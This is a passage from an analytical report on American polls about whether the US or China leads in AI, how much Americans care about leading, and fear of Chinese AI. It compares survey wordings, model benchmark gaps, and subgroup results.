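Twelve percent answered "moving ahead" to Gallup's question about the present. That question removes the mismatch in time, but it still doesn't compare the United States with a single rival. The Reagan Institute's question from November 2025 is a closer match to the space race because it is about the present and specifically about China. In that poll, 30 percent put the United States ahead, twice the figure in Semafor's comparison.

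Even that gap might not be real, because Semafor does not give the full wording from 1965 or say whether people could answer that the two countries were level. If they could not, the fairer modern figure would be closer to the 51 percent among people who named a country, leaving little or no difference. These results therefore don't establish that Americans are less confident about AI now than they were about space in 1965, though they may well be.

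### Other surveys that repeat

Gallup and SCSP repeated their survey in June 2026 with 3,152 adults. In Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68 percent called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60 percent a year earlier, while trust in AI barely changed. The summary includes no comparison of how people rate their country's position. If more people now feel informed, more may be willing to name a leader, so the shares naming the US and China could both rise without anyone switching from one country to the other.

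Public First has polled Americans about AI every year since 2023, but most of the questions it repeats are not about who leads the AI race. Dahlkamp reports that 39 percent thought AI would make society better in 2024, 40 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026, while the share expecting it to make society worse rose from 34 to 40 percent. These figures show a trend in how people feel about AI, but they don't measure which country people think is winning.

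Public First let people choose up to three leading countries in 2023, so that result can't be compared with later ones. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) includes no result on who was ahead. According to a slide heading in Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), just over a quarter of American respondents believed that China had "already taken the lead", compared with 24 percent in 2026. If the firm used the same question both times, the share barely changed, but the heading doesn't give the wording, so the comparison still needs to be confirmed.

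In June 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 1,022 American adults about AI and quantum computing. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, by Smeltz and El Baz, describes results on risks, benefits and regulation, but not on who leads the AI race.

News coverage often implies a trend that none of these surveys shows. Politico's subheading on the 2026 Public First poll says that people in allied countries "increasingly see China" as the leader, but Dahlkamp gives earlier figures only on whether AI will make life better. The South China Morning Post's story on Pew's poll, by Seth and Quaggin, has a headline that begins "More Americans think". The comparison is with the share who chose the United States, but a hurried reader could easily think it is with the previous year. Pew Research Center's questionnaire lists only one date for the question, June 2026.

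A steady total can also hide large changes within the parties. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States is losing ground to other countries in scientific achievement. According to IFLScience, the share of Democrats who thought so rose by 28 points to 65 percent between 2023 and the latest survey, while the share of Republicans fell by 12 points to about a third. If each party made up half of the public, the total would have risen by only 8 points.

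Beliefs about AI could have moved in the same way, because the White House changed hands between the Reagan Institute's 2024 and 2025 surveys. Republicans may have become more confident in American AI under Trump while Democrats became less confident. If so, domestic politics would explain more of the 4-point fall in the total than DeepSeek would. Testing this requires the results by party for both years.

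## Checking the belief against the evidence, and finding who holds it

Three times as many Pew respondents said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was. Whether they were wrong depends on what "more advanced" means. American companies make the most capable models, and the United States has far more computing power and private investment. China publishes more research, obtains more patents, installs more industrial robots and makes the most popular downloadable models. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers and companies were focused more on "running several different AI races" than on the race for the most powerful model (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

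### Where each country leads

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual statistical report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), has the fullest set of figures. The investment figures below come from its summary, and the counts of models and data centers come from its research chapter, *Research and Development* (2026). The figures for publications, patents and robots come from an article about the index, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The comparison of the best models comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests of AI models into one index, and the comparison of downloads comes from Chan.

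| Measure | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models since 2023 | Best throughout | 7 months behind on average | US |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | US |
| Data centers, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | US |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | US |
| Share of the world's AI publications | Smaller | 23.2% | China |
| Share of the world's AI patents | Smaller | 69.7% | China |
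| Industrial robot installations | Fewer | About 9 times the US rate | China |
| Downloads of open-weight models | Fewer | More | China |

American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones, but the lead is hard to express as one number. According to Epoch AI, the gap has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023. In the spring of 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months.

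The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's 78 percent. Private tests are harder to game because developers cannot train their models on the questions. CAISI works for one of the two competing governments, which is a reason for some caution, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

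Stanford's researchers nevertheless describe the gap as "effectively closed". Their chapter on models, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), relies on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points or 2.7 percent. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where the difference between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

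1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters should therefore prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The 2.7 percent gap means very little because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but turn the same gap into 8.4 percent.

An eight-month lag and a 56 percent win rate can both be correct, because people who vote on everyday answers may see little difference between two good models that differ a lot on long programming tasks. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena rating may partly reflect tuning for the site.

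The gap was shrinking when Pew ran its survey. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to around 3 percent after DeepSeek released another model in September, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages also depend on the scale of the underlying tests, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

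The narrowing may not last. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The reasons included American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Test results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot released in July, can support opposite headlines. On 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The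 government test covers only hacking skills, but the testers had no stake in selling the model.

The American advantage is larger in computing power than in models. Data center counts are a crude measure because they ignore size, but spending plans also suggest an American advantage. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year.

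American companies also design most of the chips. Nvidia's chips alone provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and those of China's Huawei provide a small but growing share, according to Stanford HAI. However, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the leading chips, so the American lead is more in design and ownership than in manufacturing. China is replacing foreign chips with its own, which made up 41 percent of its AI chip market in 2025, by Chan's figures. He expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's, partly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

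Stanford HAI acknowledges that the gap in private investment exaggerates the difference in total spending, because the Chinese government also invests through its own funds. Chan mentions a new state venture fund of $138 billion. Even if all of it went to AI in a single year, which is very unlikely, China's total would be only about half of American private investment.

China's lead in research is mostly in volume. Stanford HAI counts only publications in English, so it may understate Chinese output, but the number of papers doesn't measure their quality. Citations are somewhat better evidence of quality. China also leads in total citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. China obtains far more patents than the United States, but American patents have more influence on later inventions. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers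 than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

Robot installations measure manufacturing as much as AI, since many industrial robots repeat programmed movements. The two countries are closer in products that depend more on AI. Stanford HAI reports that the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 driverless trips a week in 2025, while China's Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides. Apollo Go's total averages about 210,000 a week if it covers one year. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving technology and in the AI models that control robots, but may struggle to match China in mass-producing robots because China already has the suppliers.

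China's clearest lead within AI itself is in *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen. Price is part of the appeal. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests. China Daily reports that in the 30 days to early October, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That ranking leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

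These models are popular, but they aren't at the frontier. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the lag in hacking skills is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). China also has more companies near the top. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

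### How far the belief is mistaken

The belief that China is "more advanced" was wrong about the most capable models when Pew asked, and it was still wrong in the fall of 2026. It is even harder to defend for computing power or private investment. But China's best models trail the best American ones by only months, and respondents who called the two countries "about equally advanced" have a reasonable case, since the Stanford researchers reached much the same conclusion from Arena's ratings.

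The belief is defensible if "developing AI" means producing research, building AI into factories and machines, or supplying the models that developers around the world download. It would also be defensible as a belief about which country has been catching up, but Pew asked about the countries' current positions.

Pew did not ask respondents what they had in mind, so nobody knows how many of the 36 percent who named China were mistaken about AI models and how many were thinking of robots. Their answer conflicts with the main tests of AI models, but the poll doesn't show that all of them were misinformed, and pollsters shouldn't score the question as if it had one right answer.

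### Who thinks China is ahead

Pew Research Center published the answers by sex, party and use of AI chatbots. The party groups include people who only lean toward a party. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | US ahead | About equal | China ahead | Not sure | US share of those naming a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% | 37% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% | 15% |
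| Republicans | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| Democrats | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% | 17% |
| Chatbot users | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% | 31% |
| Non-users | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% | 20% |

More people named China than the United States in every group. If each group is roughly half of the sample, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so the 13-point gap between the parties and the 10-point gap between the sexes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

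These comparisons are more reliable than the national totals because all of Pew's respondents came from the same panel and answered the same question. They would still mislead if, for example, Democrats and Republicans understood "more advanced" differently.

Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to be unsure, so the gap between them comes from which answers they chose. This is also partly true of the gap between men and women. Nearly half of each group named one of the two countries, but women chose China over the United States by almost six to one, and men by less than two to one.

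Party explains little of the 10-point difference between women and men, although women are more likely to be Democrats. Even if the Democratic share were 20 points higher among women, which is more than polls usually find, the 13-point gap between the parties would raise the share of women naming China by only about 3 points (0.20 × 13). Chatbot use doesn't explain the rest, because users and non-users named China equally often, and its cause has not been established.

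### Why they might think so

Four explanations are plausible: low knowledge of AI, distrust of the US government, a general belief in American decline, and news coverage of Chinese releases. Pew's breakdown allows a rough test of the knowledge explanation and gives indirect evidence on distrust. A separate poll shows how common the belief in decline is, but not whether it affects views of AI. No data show what news the respondents had seen.

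Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China as the leader, at 36 percent of each group. If people named China because they knew little about AI, non-users should have named it more often. Non-users were 10 points more likely to be unsure, 7 points less likely to name the United States and 4 points less likely to call the countries equal. Low familiarity thus seems to go with having no opinion more than with thinking that China is ahead. However, chatbot use is only a rough measure of knowledge, since someone can use ChatGPT every day without following the industry. Asking respondents a few factual questions about AI companies would be a better test.

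Only 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure for any country in a survey that Stanford HAI cites. But distrusting regulators is different from doubting American companies, and no published crosstab connects the two. The party gap fits the explanation better, because Democrats may be reluctant to credit the country with success under a Republican president. It also fits other explanations, since Republicans may be repeating Trump's claim of a large lead or answering out of loyalty.

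Distrust of the Trump administration could at most explain why Democrats named China more often than Republicans did. It doesn't explain why Republicans, whose party holds the White House, also put China ahead in Pew's survey, by 30 to 17 percent.

A broader belief in American decline could affect both parties. In a nationally representative poll released in January and designed by Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, most Americans thought their country was declining in global power and influence. Nearly two-thirds said that China's power equaled or exceeded that of the United States. People who have never thought about AI models might rely on this general impression when asked about them.

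"Equaled or exceeded" combines two answers, though, and fewer people think China is stronger. A quarter of young Americans said China had more power and influence than the United States, compared with 12 percent of those aged 65 and older, according to Axios' *Younger Americans see U.S. dominance slipping to China* (2026). If the ages in between fell within that range, no more than about 25 percent of all adults thought so. If Pew's 36 percent is comparable, at least 36 − 25 = 11 percent of adults put China ahead in AI without thinking it more powerful overall. They may still believe the United States is declining, but they must have had another reason to put China first in AI.

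If a general sense of decline shapes views of AI, younger adults should name China more often than older ones in Pew's survey too. Pew's published breakdown for this question doesn't include age, but an analyst with the full data could check. The best existing evidence is that all ten of the Reagan Institute's ratings of the United States rose between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that general confidence in the country affects answers about AI.

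News coverage may contribute to the belief that China is ahead, because a strong Chinese model is more surprising than another strong American one. Stanford HAI recounts that the sell-off after DeepSeek's R1 temporarily cut more than a trillion dollars from the value of large American technology stocks. Later stories often described China as gaining. Two months before Pew's survey, Fortune (2026) reported that China had "taken a bite out of the U.S.'s lead". A careful reader would conclude that the United States was still ahead, but someone who saw only a few such headlines might remember that China was winning. Kimi K3, which DW (2026) called the latest Chinese model to "rock financial markets", cannot have affected Pew's results because it came out about three weeks after Pew finished interviewing.

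A survey could ask people which Chinese models they had heard of and test whether those who had heard of more were more likely to say China is ahead. Even a strong link wouldn't show that hearing about the models caused the belief, because people who already think China is ahead may pay more attention to such news. Asking "What makes you say that?" straight after Pew's question would be more informative and add little to the survey's cost. The answers would show how many respondents mention DeepSeek, robots, American politics or national decline, and how many say they were guessing.

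## Measuring how much Americans care about leading

Published figures for how many Americans think leading in AI is important range from about a fifth to four fifths. Most of that range comes from how pollsters and journalists group the answers. The main polls found fairly similar opinions, but those opinions look strong or weak depending on whether the pollster also asked about other goals.

### Rating the goal alone

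Vigers and Lall report that 79 percent of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey with SCSP called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI technology than other countries. That spring RAND, an American policy research institute, asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel how important it was for the country to be the world leader in AI "development and use". On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72 percent chose 6 or higher, and 37 percent chose 10.

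In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked how important it was, "if at all", for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Twenty-two percent said extremely important, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, 13 percent not too and 9 percent not at all.

Pew's article reports the top two answers together, as 43 percent. Adding the 34 percent who said "somewhat important" gives 77 percent, close to Gallup's 79. Gallup's figure therefore probably includes many people who find leadership only mildly important. Because the two figures use different cutoffs, the gap between Gallup's 79 percent in 2025 and Pew's 43 percent in 2026 is not evidence that interest in leading collapsed.

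RAND's full results allow the same exercise:

| Poll | Strongest answer only | Strict line | Loose line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 22% ("extremely") | 43% ("extremely" or "very") | 77% (also "somewhat") |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 37% (10) | 44% (9 or 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | – | – | 79% ("important") |

A 9 on RAND's scale is not necessarily equivalent to "very important", so the match between 44 and 43 percent is partly luck. Still, RAND's headline says a majority see American leadership as "crucial", and its data would have supported a headline about a minority equally well. If RAND had also counted the people who chose the midpoint, 5, the majority would have risen to 85 percent.

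RAND's published table numbers the answers from 1 to 11, although the scale ran from 0 to 10. The 7.4 percent listed under "10" is therefore the share who chose 9.

In RAND's survey, 37 percent chose the strongest answer, compared with 22 percent in Pew's. The simpler explanation is that the surveys used different scales, though opinion may have cooled in the year between them. People who answer on a scale from 0 to 10 tend to choose 0, 5 or 10. In RAND's survey, 6 percent chose 0 and 13 percent chose 5, while fewer than 4 percent chose each number from 1 to 4. Some of the people who chose 10 probably meant only that leading was important, and would have chosen "very" or even "somewhat" important if RAND had offered words.

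Pew didn't let respondents say they were unsure how important leading was, although a third of the same people had just said they were not sure which country was ahead. Some of them presumably chose "somewhat important" as a noncommittal answer. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*, a survey of 1,509 Americans from the summer of 2025, let people say they were unfamiliar with the topic, and 11 percent did. It found that 33 percent were extremely or very concerned about foreign nations winning the race and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, compared with Pew's 43 and 34 percent for importance. The lower figures could also come from the word "concerned", because someone who cares about winning but is sure the United States will win has no reason to worry.

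A "don't know" option can have a far larger effect when people have to judge a policy. In TIPP's January 2025 poll for Issues & Insights, 54 percent wanted more government investment in AI. Five months later, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked whether federal investment in technologies such as AI and quantum computing should rise, fall or stay the same. Smeltz and El Baz report that 19 percent wanted an increase, while 41 percent said they did not know enough to answer. TIPP's question also mentioned China, and the Chicago Council's included quantum computing, which few people know much about, so the "don't know" option cannot account for the whole difference. Still, many people who say they support competing with China may have no settled view on what the country should spend to do it.

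Americans also tend to say yes when pollsters ask whether their country should be first at something. In the Reagan Institute's November 2025 survey, 87 percent said it was important to them that the American military be the most powerful in the world, and 57 percent said it was extremely important. In Pew's survey, 22 percent said leading in AI was extremely important. The pollsters and scales differ, but the 35-point gap suggests that Americans care much less about leading in AI than about military power.

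RAND's question did not require respondents to weigh winning the AI race against other priorities. It therefore cannot support RAND's conclusion that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority".

### Rating it beside other goals

A poll by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, is a better test of priorities. The center interviewed 2,140 adults online or by telephone between September 24 and 28, 2026, and asked how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

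The respondents belonged to AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), NORC draws households from a list that covers about 97 percent of the country's household population, and recruits by mail, email, telephone and home visits. The visits help bring in people who would ignore a letter. The list misses people whose only address is a post office box, as well as some newly built homes.

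The poll's margin of error is 2.9 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,140 people.

About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Majorities gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune. Competing with China ranked last of the six goals, though the gap between it and innovation may be due to chance.

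Neither article's text gives an exact percentage for competition. Fortune describes the goal as competing with China, while Labow's article describes it as competition with other countries. The pollster's topline is a better source for quoting both the wording and the number.

"Slightly fewer" than half is close to the 43 percent who gave the same two answers to Pew, so placing the goal in a list apparently did little to change how highly people rated it. The list does let readers compare it with other goals. Support of 43 percent looks substantial on its own but modest next to the 80 percent for human control.

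The totals also put limits on how individual respondents ranked the two goals. If 80 percent rated human control highly and fewer than 50 percent rated competition highly, then more than

80 − 50 = 30 percent

must have rated human control highly without doing the same for competition. At most 20 percent can have done the reverse, because only 20 percent failed to rate human control highly. So more people put human control above competition than put competition above human control, at least when the dividing line falls between "very" and "somewhat" important. The remaining respondents gave both goals a high rating or gave neither one, and the totals don't show which they would choose in a conflict.

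Ties like these are common when people rate a list. Smeltz and El Baz found that majorities gave one of the top two ratings to every threat and benefit of new technology on their list, so they reported only the share who chose the highest rating for each.

Two other polls used comparisons, but both came from organizations with an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes one commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens. Support for AI guardrails and for protecting copyright was higher than agreement that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The article's text gives no percentages, and the question about China covered all technology, not just AI. The result would be weak evidence on its own, since a sponsor can choose attractive wording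 for the policies it favors, but it agrees with the AP-NORC poll, whose pollsters had no stake in copyright.

National Security Action, an advocacy group critical of President Trump's foreign policy, asked voters for their top five foreign policy goals. Sixteen percent of Democrats, 27 percent of independents and 30 percent of Republicans included "preventing China from becoming the dominant world power" (*American Public Opinion on Trump's Approach to China*, 2025). The summary describes these shares as "only" 16, 27 and 30 percent, but it doesn't give the number of goals on the list, so we can't tell whether they are low. If every voter picked five goals from a list of 10, each goal would get 50 percent on average. With a list of 20, the average would be 25 percent, and the figures for independents and Republicans would be above it.

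A goal that someone ranks sixth also counts the same as one they oppose. The question was about world power in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about AI. Someone might want to lead in AI for its medical benefits without caring much which country dominates the world. Someone else might fear Chinese dominance but think AI has little to do with it.

### Who cares most

The Pew Research Center results by group show large differences. The party groups again include people who lean toward a party.

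| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and older | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
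| Republicans | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Age makes the biggest difference. The oldest group was 30 points more likely than the youngest to call leadership extremely or very important, and even if each group had only 400 people, the margin of error on that gap would be under 7 points. Adults under 30 were also the only group in which more people called leadership unimportant than called it extremely or very important. Party explains little of the age gap, although older Americans are more likely to be Republicans. If the Republican share were 25 points higher among the oldest adults than among the youngest, the 20-point difference between the parties would account for about 5 of the 30 points (0.25 × 20).

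RAND found the same pattern a year earlier with a different panel. Men rated leadership higher than women did, ratings tended to rise with age, and people with no more than a high school diploma gave lower ratings than everyone else. The AP-NORC poll found a similar party difference, with Republicans more likely than Democrats to say that competing with other countries was highly important.

The party gap seems to be about AI more than about American leadership in general. In October 2025, Pew asked more than 5,000 people how important it is for the US to be a world leader in science. A majority thought it important, according to Scientific American's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Science, but Some Think the U.S. Is Lagging Behind*. More than half of each party called it *very* important, with Democrats slightly ahead, according to e-mc2.gr's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing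 or Gaining Ground in Science?*, which reproduces Pew's text. One possible reason for the gap on AI is that Democrats now associate AI leadership with Trump, who has made it a slogan. Another is that they see more harm in the technology itself. In the TIPP poll from Trump's second week back in office, 61 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats favored investing more to compete with China. That gap is narrower, but the question was too different from Pew's to show that the parties have since moved apart.

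Men and Republicans care more about leading, but women and Democrats are more likely to think China is ahead. Both beliefs are supposed to make people resist slower AI development, yet the groups more likely to hold one are less likely to hold the other. This may not be true of individuals. Within each party, for example, the people who think China is ahead could be the ones who care most about leading. Checking this would require a crosstab of Pew's two questions.

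### Why leading matters to people

Pollsters have rarely asked Americans why they want the United States to lead in AI. None of the surveys above included a question about whether the reason was military strength, jobs, democratic values or national pride. Writers often supply the reason themselves. Issues & Insights, for instance, explained its results by saying that Americans dislike the idea of a leading AI program taking political direction from a communist government, but its poll had no question about communism or political values.

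Knowing why people want the United States to lead would be politically useful, because people with different reasons might support different policies. Someone who wants to lead for military reasons might accept long delays for consumer chatbots if defense projects continued. Someone who wants American companies to sell more AI abroad might not accept those delays. Someone who wants the United States to set safety standards for everyone else might welcome stricter rules.

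Gallup's 2025 survey offers indirect evidence for a military motive. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 to 39 percent, but that opinion shifted when the question supposed another country was building them. Gallup also reports that men, Republicans and older adults were more likely to expect AI to improve national security. The same groups gave leadership the highest ratings in Pew's poll. This overlap may reflect a military motive, but these groups might rate American leadership highly on almost any subject.

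In the Reagan Institute's 2025 survey, 27 percent of respondents thought integrating AI further into the military was a good idea. After the pollsters told them that military experts thought this could give the United States a strategic advantage over China, support rose to 38 percent, still a minority. The same people answered both times, so some may have changed their answer because they sensed what the interviewer wanted to hear.

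Jobs seem a less likely reason for wanting to lead. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 56 percent said AI hurt job creation and 21 percent said it helped. For the national economy, 42 percent said it hurt and 27 percent said it helped. Competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more people said AI helped than hurt, by 38 to 32 percent. Voters could still want the lead for economic reasons if they think AI will destroy jobs anyway and would rather the profits stay in the United States.

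RAND offers a third interpretation, that many Americans want the country to seize the opportunities of a promising technology. It found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI rated leadership higher, even among people of the same age, sex and education. A comparison that ignored age would understate this link, because younger people tend to be more familiar with AI but care less about leading. In the Chicago Council's poll, 76 percent of Generation Z were at least somewhat familiar with AI, compared with 47 percent of baby boomers. But RAND doesn't list party among its controls, and familiarity is a poor measure of hope, since people can know AI well because they like it or because their job depends on keeping up with it.

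People may also mean different things by leading. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 42 percent wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14 percent independently, including 19 percent of Republicans. Many people who call American leadership important apparently don't object to developing AI with other countries.

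An open question straight after the rating would be the best way to find the reasons, because a list would suggest answers to people who had none. Once a pollster knows the common answers, a closed version is cheaper to repeat:

> You said it is important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. What is the main reason?
>
> To keep the country safe from attack / To create jobs and economic growth / So that democracies set the rules for AI / Because the United States should be first in major technologies / Some other reason / Not sure

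The pollster should rotate the first four answers and ask people who said leading was unimportant a matching question. These people may reject the race, distrust the companies that would win it, or not care about AI, and these views have very different implications for policy.

### Choosing a format

The right format depends on which claim the poll has to support.

| Claim to test | Format | Main weakness |
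|---|---|---|
| How many people care about leading | One rating question, with every answer published | Agreeing costs nothing, so the totals run high |
| Whether people care more about leading than about other AI goals | The same rating scale for a list of goals | People can rate everything highly |
| Which goals come first | Choosing or ranking goals from a list | The result depends on the list and hides how much people care |
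| What people would give up to lead | A choice between leading and a stated cost | The result depends on how the pollster describes the cost |

Pew's question is the best one to repeat for a single rating of how much Americans care about leading, because its answer options are in words and Pew has published the share choosing each. There is no trend yet, since Pew's questionnaire lists only June 2026 and Gallup's summary of its own 2026 survey gives no new figure for the importance of leading. A pollster who wants to add a "not sure" option should use a split-ballot test, offering it to only half the sample so that the other half stays comparable with Pew's.

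If a poll asks respondents to rate a list of goals, the pollster should choose the goals before seeing any results, ideally with people from both sides of the argument, and show them in random order. Respondents who give several goals their highest rating can then pick the one that matters most. This adds one question and breaks many of the ties.

For a long list of goals, *best-worst scaling* works better than asking for a top five. Respondents see four or five goals at a time, pick the most and least important, and repeat this with other sets. The pollster uses these choices to rank the whole list. Respondents don't have to rank 20 goals at once, but they also can't call them all crucial. Some goal always comes last, even if everyone thinks it's important, so the survey should also include at least one ordinary rating question.

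A pollster who wants to learn whether people would accept losing the lead in return for safety has to state that trade-off in the question, as in the survey Swartz describes. If the same survey also asks people to rate how important leading is, the rating should come first, because people who have just chosen safety over the lead may understate the lead's importance to be consistent.

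## Measuring fear of Chinese AI

Perceived threat covers several fears, and a person can have one without the others. People may worry that China will take the lead in AI, that a foreign government will use AI to attack the United States, that Chinese apps will pass their data to Beijing, or that rivalry between the two countries will lead to war. Pollsters have asked about all four, but usually only the questions about who leads mention both China and AI.

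Two of the best results come from the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). Half of its 1,254 respondents received the questions about China, between May 26 and June 3. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report the figure on attacks from Gallup's 2025 survey with SCSP. The figure on conflict comes from a summary of voters' opinions that National Security Action published in July 2025.

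| Fear | Best result | Source | Missing from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| China takes the lead in AI | 75% concerned, 45% extremely | Reagan Institute | Why it would matter |
| A foreign government attacks with AI | 87% think it at least somewhat likely, 43% very | Vigers and Lall | China |
| China collects Americans' data | 81% concerned about spying on citizens, 53% extremely | Reagan Institute | AI and apps |
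| Rivalry ends in conflict | 70% fear escalation more than a lack of firmness | National Security Action | AI |

### Concern about China taking the lead

In the same survey that measured the importance of leading, RAND asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 38 percent chose 10 and 72 percent chose 6 or higher. In the Reagan Institute's survey, 45 percent chose "extremely concerned", but the difference from RAND's 38 percent doesn't clearly indicate greater concern. The Reagan Institute's next answer down was "somewhat concerned", so people who were very concerned had to choose between the two.

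TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) produced a similar total. The polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 how concerning it was that "adversaries of the United States, like China, could be winning" the AI race. Thirty-three percent said very concerning and 36 percent said somewhat concerning, or 69 percent combined.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, paid for the poll, and many of the later questions argue for one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Those arguments can't have influenced the 69 percent, because they came afterwards. The wording of the question itself may have, since it calls China an adversary and suggests that China might be winning. But RAND and the Reagan Institute got slightly higher totals without that language, so the sponsor probably didn't inflate the result by much.

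Just before that question, the same voters said who was leading the race. Forty-eight percent named the United States, 25 percent named China and 25 percent were unsure. At least

69 − 25 = 44 percent

of voters therefore found the prospect of China winning concerning without believing that China was ahead.

Morning Consult's 48 to 25 split is close to Public First's 51 to 24 and far from Pew's 12 to 36. Like Public First, Morning Consult asked who was "leading" and apparently did not let people call the race a tie. It also generally recruits from opt-in panels. The result makes it less likely that Public First's sample was a fluke, but the question wording and the type of panel could explain the gap with Pew equally well.

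Anyone quoting the TechNet poll should use the questionnaire rather than the summary at the front. The summary says an overwhelming majority are concerned "that other countries are moving faster than the U.S. on AI", but cites the wrong question. The correct question presented it as a fact that other countries were moving faster, although nearly half of respondents had just said the United States was leading.

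### Views of AI or views of China?

RAND also tried to explain the concern. Respondents rated their familiarity with applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars from 0 to 10. RAND then tested whether familiarity was related to the importance rating and, separately, to the concern rating, holding sex, education and age constant.

People more familiar with AI gave higher importance ratings, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that the worry comes from broader views of China as a competitor "rather than fears about AI specifically". The reasoning seems to be that if people feared a Chinese lead because of what AI can do, their worry should vary with how well they know the technology.

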